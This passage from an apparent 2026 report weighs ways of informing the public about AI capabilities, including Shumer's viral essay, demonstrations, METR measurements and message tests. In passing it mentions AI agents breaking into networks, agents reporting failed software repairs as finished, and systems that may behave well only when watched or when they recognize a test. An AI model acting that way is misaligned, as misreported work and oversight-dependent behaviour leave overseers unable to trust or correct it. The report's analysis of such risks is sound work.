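The agents of July 2026 had some of the features the post describes. Washington responded with bills, hearings and a voluntary accord, which was a real response but much smaller than its response to COVID. The author could fairly answer that the agents were taking part in a hacking test and had not chosen to live as hackers. COVID also threatened people's own families within weeks, while most Americans never noticed the break-in.

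This argument is hard to prove wrong, because whenever a system fails to alarm people, a defender can say that it wasn't general or autonomous enough. To make the argument testable, someone would have to say in advance which behavior should change minds, such as an agent copying itself to outside computers and staying there for a month despite efforts to remove it. If that happened and Congress did nothing new within a year, it would be strong evidence against the argument.

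## Ways of informing people about current AI, and their costs

There are several ways to inform the public about what AI can do now without waiting for another break-in. They include persuading people to use a frontier system, giving a demonstration, publishing measurements, writing an essay, teaching a class, and starting from a harm people already worry about. There is little evidence on how well any of these methods work, and each can replace one wrong idea of AI with another.

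### Using a frontier system

The simplest method is to have people try a good model on work they understand. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) told readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT and to pick the most capable model in the settings, because the apps often default to a faster, weaker one. He then told them to give it real work, such as drafting a counterproposal to an entire contract. He promised that readers who spent an hour a day on something new would, within six months, understand what was coming better than 99% of the people around them.

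This addresses two causes of the lag, old impressions and free versions. People also see both failures and successes, on tasks that AI companies didn't choose. But it won't reach anyone who dislikes AI too much to try it, and people mostly learn what AI can do in their own line of work. An accountant could follow Shumer's advice for six months and still not know how well an AI agent can break into a network.

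Using AI may not make people more worried, either. In the British experiment described earlier, people encouraged to use ChatGPT became less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, sorted them into 20 groups by their attitudes, and described one group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", that doesn't fit this pattern. They use AI avidly and are more likely than average to trust it with their money, yet they worry acutely about its risks, especially to their jobs. The paper singled them out partly because they were worried, so the finding shows that heavy users can be worried, not that using AI causes worry.

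Users can also misjudge what they have just seen. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known skeptic of language models, mentions a METR study in which programmers sometimes believed AI had made them much more productive when it had slowed them down (Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*). The journal article *Ask Me Anything* (2026) treats the excitement over ChatGPT's release as hype, although the chatbot had gained 100 million users by February 2023. Apparently, many people can try a system without their expectations of it becoming realistic.

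Shumer's own rule of thumb shows how experience can mislead. He wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. If "kind of works" means a 50% success rate, the time horizon formula from the start of the report, with b set to 1, gives a success rate six months later of 64% if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 74% if it doubles every four. To reach 95%, the horizon would have to grow 19-fold, which takes about 17 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower one.

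### Demonstrations

A demonstration can show people things they would never try themselves, and it takes minutes instead of months. AI Digest makes interactive web pages about what current models can do. Its best-known project, the AI Village, gives several AI agents a computer each and a group chat, sets them a goal and lets anyone watch online. The agents' first goal, in spring 2025, was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000. CivAI, a non-profit in California, shows officials and the public how AI can help people do harm, for example by writing a convincing scam message aimed at a particular person.

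These two kinds of demonstration correct different mistakes. The Village shows agents at work to people who know AI only as a chatbot, and because it runs for hours in public, they can see the agents get stuck as well as succeed. CivAI shows concrete examples of misuse to officials, few of whom feel well informed about AI. But a legislator who has just seen a fake video of herself will probably want a law against fake videos, because she has watched a person misuse a tool, which has little to do with whether AI could escape human control.

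Neither organization seems to have published a controlled study of what its audience believed before and after. The survey at the Harvard talk comes closest, but it tested an argument about future AI, not a demonstration of present AI. Visitor numbers or a legislator's thanks would not show what people learned, since an audience can enjoy a demonstration and learn the wrong thing from it.

The most obvious danger is selection. Suppose that a system succeeds at a task 10% of the time, and the presenter records 20 attempts. The chance of at least one success to show is

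1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A hostile presenter can do the same with a good system. If it succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

It is easy to get a genuine recording of a bad AI system succeeding or a good one failing, so someone who sees only one recording can't tell how good the system is. A live demonstration is somewhat more informative because the presenter can't discard the failures. But presenters usually choose a task they have rehearsed, and the audience sees it only once.

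### Measurements in plain terms

Measurement helps correct for selection because it counts failures too. METR's time-horizon chart is the best-known example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier systems, sometimes before their release, and publishes reports on abilities such as hacking. It has no product to sell, and the abilities it tests are more relevant to loss of control than anything most people do with a chatbot.

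It is hard to describe results in words that people outside the field will understand correctly. Instead of "a time horizon of 12 hours", a report could say that the model completes about 50 of 100 software jobs that each take a skilled person 12 hours. If b is 1, it also completes about 80 of 100 three-hour jobs and 92 of 100 one-hour jobs. From these numbers, readers can see both how capable the model is and how often it fails.

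*From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research showing that almost everyone underestimates exponential growth, including highly educated people who know about the bias, so a chart of the trend that curves sharply upward may alarm people without helping them predict the next point. It's probably better to state what the best model could do a year ago, what it can do now and what it will do next year if the trend continues. This is a guess, because I know of no experiment that has compared the two approaches, and the experiments described earlier did not use METR's chart.

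Plain measurements are much harder to make outside programming. *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) discusses GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in fields such as law and health care. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 matched human experts across a range of these tasks, but the experts who judged the results agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human judgments 66% of the time. Kahn concludes that an automated check of professional work might be wrong a third of the time, which goes too far because experts can disagree about which of two good reports is better. But he is right that a headline such as "AI matches experts" needs a wide margin of error.

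### The case of "Something Big Is Happening"

Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite. He posted his 5,000-word essay, "Something Big Is Happening", on the social network X on 10 February 2026, and Fortune published a shorter version the next day. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had noticed that a pandemic was coming. He wrote that his job had already changed: he would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and return to find the app built, tested and usually perfect. He predicted that the work of lawyers, accountants and doctors would change next.

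The essay states step 1 of the argument almost word for word. Shumer wrote that "the gap between public perception and current reality is now enormous", and called it dangerous because it kept people from preparing. He blamed the gap on impressions from 2023 and 2024, and on free versions that he said were more than a year behind the paid ones. But he wanted readers to prepare for losing their jobs, and said little about losing control of AI. Fortune's version had even less on this, because it left out the passages on METR's measurements and on AI helping to build its successors.

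Kahn reported that the essay had 55 million views within about a day, and Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, reported more than 80 million a week later. *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) warns that X's figures are not always reliable, and a view may only mean that the post appeared on someone's screen. According to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning*, the post had 53,000 likes when it had 33 million views, or about one like for every 620 views. Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after they read the essay, so we don't know how it affected their beliefs.

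Several people checked Shumer's claims. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a newsletter article, found the facts largely solid. The new models existed, METR's trend was real, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The newsletter's author also found Claude Code hugely valuable, but said it had made basic mistakes three times that day and could not be left unattended for four hours. The newsletter's main criticism was that Shumer assumed progress in software would carry over to all other office work.

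Kahn doubted that it would. His reason was much the same as Karpathy's, that a computer can test code but not a legal strategy or a treatment plan. He also reported Marcus's objection that Shumer cited METR's time horizons without mentioning the success rate. Marcus told him that no AI could reliably do every five-hour task that humans can, "or even close".

The time horizon formula can put a number on this. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that impressed Shumer, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With b set to 1, it would complete

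12 / (12 + 5) ≈ 71%

of the five-hour tasks in METR's test. Marcus was right that this isn't reliable, since few businesses want work that fails three times in ten. But someone who read only Marcus would be surprised that the figure was as high as 71%, and someone who read only Shumer would be surprised that it was so low.

In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks accepted that most people judge AI by outdated versions but rejected the comparison with Covid. The pandemic forced the whole world to react within weeks, whereas electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing. She cited a survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of companies investing in AI saw no return. She also pointed out that the comparison makes skepticism feel like dangerous denial, which is true of most arguments that begin with a warning people once ignored.

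Some of the fact-checkers thought Shumer was more or less right about the awareness gap. They objected to his forecast and to his description of current AI, which left out its errors. His essay could easily have corrected people who underestimated AI while leading others to overestimate it.

Many critics talked about the author instead. One editor, quoted by Mediaite, dismissed the essay as "AI-generated word salad" from someone with a vested interest in hype. Fanpage.it's *Cosa dice il saggio virale sull'IA* reports that Shumer readily admitted using AI to organize his thoughts and improve the writing, but said the thoughts were entirely his own. Marcus, apparently unaware of this, had mocked him for not getting an AI to write the essay. Shumer had also claimed in September 2024 to have built a top-performing model, Reflection 70B, which outside researchers could not reproduce. VentureBeat's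 *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* reports that he apologized and said he "got ahead of himself".

People disagreed about what Shumer's essay was for. Brown, in *AI Industry’s Big Flaw*, read it as a call for ordinary people to adopt AI faster. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, saw it as doomsday packaging that would put people off AI and add to the pressure on legislators to restrict it. Shumer said he had not written it to scare anyone and found the reaction "much more extreme" than he expected, according to Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*. This suggests that campaigners can't count on an essay like this to produce one particular attitude.

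### Journalism and schools

Journalists can call a critic before publishing, which essayists rarely do. Fortune ran Shumer's warning, Kahn's correction the next day, and Chilson and Frazier's celebration of AI eight days after that. A regular Fortune reader would have seen all three, but most people probably saw only one, quite possibly as a headline.

News coverage works well for people who don't know what computers could do before, because a reporter can explain why a result is surprising. But it favors unusual stories, such as a spectacular success or a ridiculous error, over gradual progress, such as an agent going from completing 60% of its tasks to 70%. Corrections also go out of date. Weeks wrote in February that free tools were at least 12 months behind, but this was much less clear by autumn, when free users had the cheapest model from a generation released that summer.

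Schools reach people who would never read an essay about AI, but they do so slowly, and the facts may be out of date before the class graduates. Textbooks could become outdated in the same way as the Ai2 quiz, which counted "AI can't write software by itself" as a correct answer. People also disagree about what lessons are for. Chilson and Frazier complain that many public schools are hostile to AI, and support a tax credit for businesses that train their staff to use it. Learning to use AI is worthwhile, but as with Shumer's hour a day, it mostly teaches people about the tasks they practice.

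A class could instead give the same ten tasks to the best available model every term, mark the results and add them to a wall chart. The pupils would see the failures, the trend and the arguments over marking. Each class would produce its own answers, so they could not go out of date, and the teacher wouldn't have to know them in advance. I don't know of any school that does this.

### Starting from harms people already know

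*From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends introducing the subject with harms that people can picture in their own lives instead of with extinction. Its evidence includes a message test with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the messages that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

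Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which scored well regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Messages about inequality and mental health scored lower, although one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

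This method is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose, but it can't show how much any message would achieve. One message would come first even if none of the 18 made people more likely to sign a petition, and the message that came last might still work. The test also measured what people said would move them, not what they did. The paper's focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning message, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

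The paper's Google search data provide some evidence of behavior. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the CAIS statement and the first international AI safety summit, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports linked a 16-year-old's suicide to a chatbot. This is a single event, and the paper acknowledges that search data are volatile, but it suggests that news of harm to one child led more people to look up regulation than several years of warnings from scientists did.

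More broadly, the paper argues that concern about familiar harms can lead to protection against catastrophes. A law prompted by chatbots that endanger children might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability. Those rules would also apply to dangerous AI agents. The paper compares this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. It also acknowledges that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, or that the industry might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

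This could work politically, but it does little to raise awareness. A parent can become furious about chatbots without learning anything about agents, so the method skips steps 1 and 2 of the argument. The paper explains that people judge how common something is by how easily they recall an example, so a tragic story makes such cases seem more common than they may be. It treats this mistake as an opportunity, but someone who promises the public an accurate picture of AI can't also take advantage of it.

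### Alarms that don't come true

In 2023, after the CAIS statement, a forum post warned campaigners that they might have succeeded too soon. Its author thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had supported it would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached. The author advised campaigners to admit that they didn't know the date, to avoid declaring victory, and to cooperate with people working on AI's present harms.

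One reply argued that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so nobody would think the early warnings foolish. The author conceded this was plausible or even likely. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that impressive products that hurt nobody would make AI look harmless, and people would accuse the "doomers" of having delayed something wonderful. A third doubted that AI would ever look harmless and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide.

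So far, events have favored the replies. The agents' break-ins and the company heads' calls for a slowdown made the warnings of 2023 look more serious by late 2026, not less. But the post's advice about dates remains good. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaigner is a reliable judge of AI. The campaigner announces that something will happen within two years. If such announcements come true 80% of the time from reliable judges and 20% of the time from unreliable ones, and this one fails, the listener's trust should fall to

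(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

Now suppose that the campaigner had said there was a 30% chance of it happening. If a reliable judge is right about that figure and the true chance is 5% when an unreliable one gives it, then nothing happens in 70% of the first cases and 95% of the second. Trust falls only to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%

With these invented numbers, the campaigner who admits uncertainty keeps about twice as much trust after the two quiet years, but makes a less exciting announcement at the start.

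Reports about present AI run much less of this risk because someone can check them immediately. Shumer's essay combined a report, his account of his Monday, with a forecast, his advice to expect near-perfect results within six months. If the forecast fails, readers may well stop believing the report too.

### Who is speaking

People have good reason to ask what a speaker stands to gain. In the five-country survey behind *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 42% thought AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they do. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that companies' announcements of new models, including the technical documents, are advertising meant to attract customers and investors. Much of the evidence about frontier systems first appears in those documents, so people will learn more about AI by reading them skeptically than by ignoring them.

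Shumer's critics had interests as well, and readers who trusted only people with nothing at stake would have almost nobody left to read. Chilson and Frazier both work with the Abundance Institute, a think tank whose Right to Compute cause they promote in the article. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting language models, and Kahn has a book predicting that AI will transform office work by 2029. The newsletter that called Shumer's facts solid belongs to someone who teaches executives to use AI.

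Offering better evidence is more practical than finding a more impartial speaker. People who can test a claim on their own laptops don't have to rely much on the credibility of whoever makes it. When they can't test it, as with hacking tests on unreleased models, a claim is more credible if it goes against the speaker's interest, such as a company's report of a break-in by its own agent. It is more credible still if an outsider ran the test. Presenters who work for an advocacy group should say so before a demonstration, because an audience that finds out afterwards may dismiss everything it saw.

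### Publicity that speeds up AI

Showing people how powerful AI is can also encourage someone to build it faster. In a forum discussion of the AI Village, one commenter worried that an easily repeated test of agents would give companies a target to train against. Another participant, who supported the Village, asked whether, if publicizing AI's abilities is harmful, campaigners should urge companies to keep quiet about them. He hoped, in what he called a leap of faith in humanity, that people outside the companies would notice that nobody understands these systems well and end the race to build them.

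The commenter answered that telling the public something companies already know does little harm, but inventing a new test that companies can run repeatedly might teach them something. The supporter accepted this. The commenter also wasn't sure that the existing Village had this problem, and worried more about larger versions of the Village.

Companies in 2026 have plenty of their own tests and data from millions of users, so a public display of agents raising money for charity surely adds very little to what they know. A large, automatically scored set of realistic tasks would add more, and METR's chart may have become something that companies like to do well on. An organization can reduce the risk by publishing the results and keeping the tasks private, but the public then has to trust the organization.

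A demonstration may have a larger effect on people who aren't engineers. A forum essay on spreading messages about AI risk describes how such efforts can go wrong. Someone tries to convince a friend that AI could be very powerful and that rushing it would be dangerous. The friend accepts the first point, which is easier to understand, but misses the second and tries to make sure that the right country or company builds AI first. The essay reports several first-hand cases of this and is most concerned about it happening with national security officials. A demonstration of current capabilities, on its own, makes only the first point.

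### Explaining and persuading

The same essay argues for teaching people the difficult part, which is how training could produce a system with dangerous aims, and why that would threaten the people who built it as well as their rivals. It says listeners should understand this well enough to hold their own in a detailed argument, not just repeat that AI safety matters. Learning that the builders would also be in danger gives listeners a reason to slow down that they wouldn't get from hearing only that AI is powerful.

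They should also understand why reassuring evidence may be misleading. If companies train early systems not to misbehave and the incidents stop, the systems may have become safe, or they may have learned to behave well only when someone could catch them. The essay compares the second possibility to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he was so good at hiding his drug use. After a year without incidents, someone who understands this comparison would ask how anyone had checked that the systems were safe, while someone who knows only that AI agents broke into Hugging Face might relax.

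Explanation of this kind is slow. The essay recommends repeated conversations with people who know you over viral messages, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which otherwise takes a very different approach, cites decades of research showing that people are swayed by opinion leaders in their own communities. One reader found the essay self-assured and rather cultish, and complained that it referred people to five or ten other essays, which referred them to still more. The complaint about further reading is a serious practical objection, because if the difficult ideas need that much preparation, most voters will never hear them.

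Persuasion can be judged by whether more people sign the petition, whatever they believe, while explanation can be judged by whether people's beliefs about AI become more accurate, even if some of them end up less worried. A campaign for a specific law might reasonably choose its messages by how well they score in a message test like the one described above, provided they are true. But a campaign that claims to close the awareness gap has to report the facts that lower concern along with those that raise it, and choosing messages by their scores would leave out the facts that lower it.

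### What an accurate demonstration must include

Suppose an organization wants to show legislators how well an AI agent can fix software bugs. It chooses a type of bug that takes a skilled programmer three hours to fix, and tests the agent on 20 examples the agent has never tried before. The numbers below are invented, but a real demonstration could report all of them on one page.

| What to report | Example |
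|---|---|
| System and date | The best model on sale this month, with its name |
| Successes | 13 of 20 repairs worked |
| Failures | 7 of 20 failed, including 2 that the agent reported as finished |
| Cost | $4 of computing per attempt, plus 15 minutes for a programmer to check it |
| Trend | Last year's best model repaired 4 of the same 20 |
| Unknown | Performance on larger programs, or without a clear description of the fault |

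The audience should see one success and one failure in full, preferably chosen at random. The most valuable failure to show is one where the agent reported that it had finished, because people who have only heard about AI's mistakes may not realize how convincing those mistakes can look. A friend of Marcus's similarly said that coding agents become more dangerous as they get closer to appearing right, because people relax.

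The success rate needs a margin of error. With 13 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. A legislator who remembers "about two thirds, give or take a fifth" remembers the result accurately. If the organization can afford 200 attempts, the range narrows to about 58% to 71%.

Cost is easy to leave out and often changes the conclusion. If a programmer earns $60 an hour, checking each attempt costs $15, and each working repair costs

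20 × ($4 + $15) / 13 ≈ $29

compared with $180 for a programmer to do it unaided. Most of the $29 is the cost of the checking. A company that skipped the checks would pay about $6 per working repair but would also receive broken ones without knowing it. With these figures, the audience can understand both why businesses want the agent and why they may be tempted to stop supervising it.

Showing the trend matters because a single demonstration goes out of date within months. The comparison has to use the same tasks and scoring for the older and newer models, and the presenter should say whether the newer model could have seen the tasks in training. Two results can't show whether progress is speeding up, so it would be better to add a third from a model released two years ago, if it is still available.

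Before the demonstration, the presenter could ask everyone to write down how many of the 20 repairs they expect to work. This takes a minute and provides evidence that existing demonstrations lack. The demonstration would then show people how far they had underestimated the agent, if most guessed 3, or overestimated it, if most guessed 19. The presenter should publish the guesses with the results, whichever way they come out.

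Presenters will most want to cut the last row of the table, but it's the most important one for explaining loss of control. Thirteen repairs show that the agent can change software without help, but not whether it would do so against instructions, whether it behaved differently because it recognized a test, or whether anyone could stop it if it ran on a computer they didn't control. A presenter who thinks any of these problems is likely should present that as an opinion and give the reasons separately.
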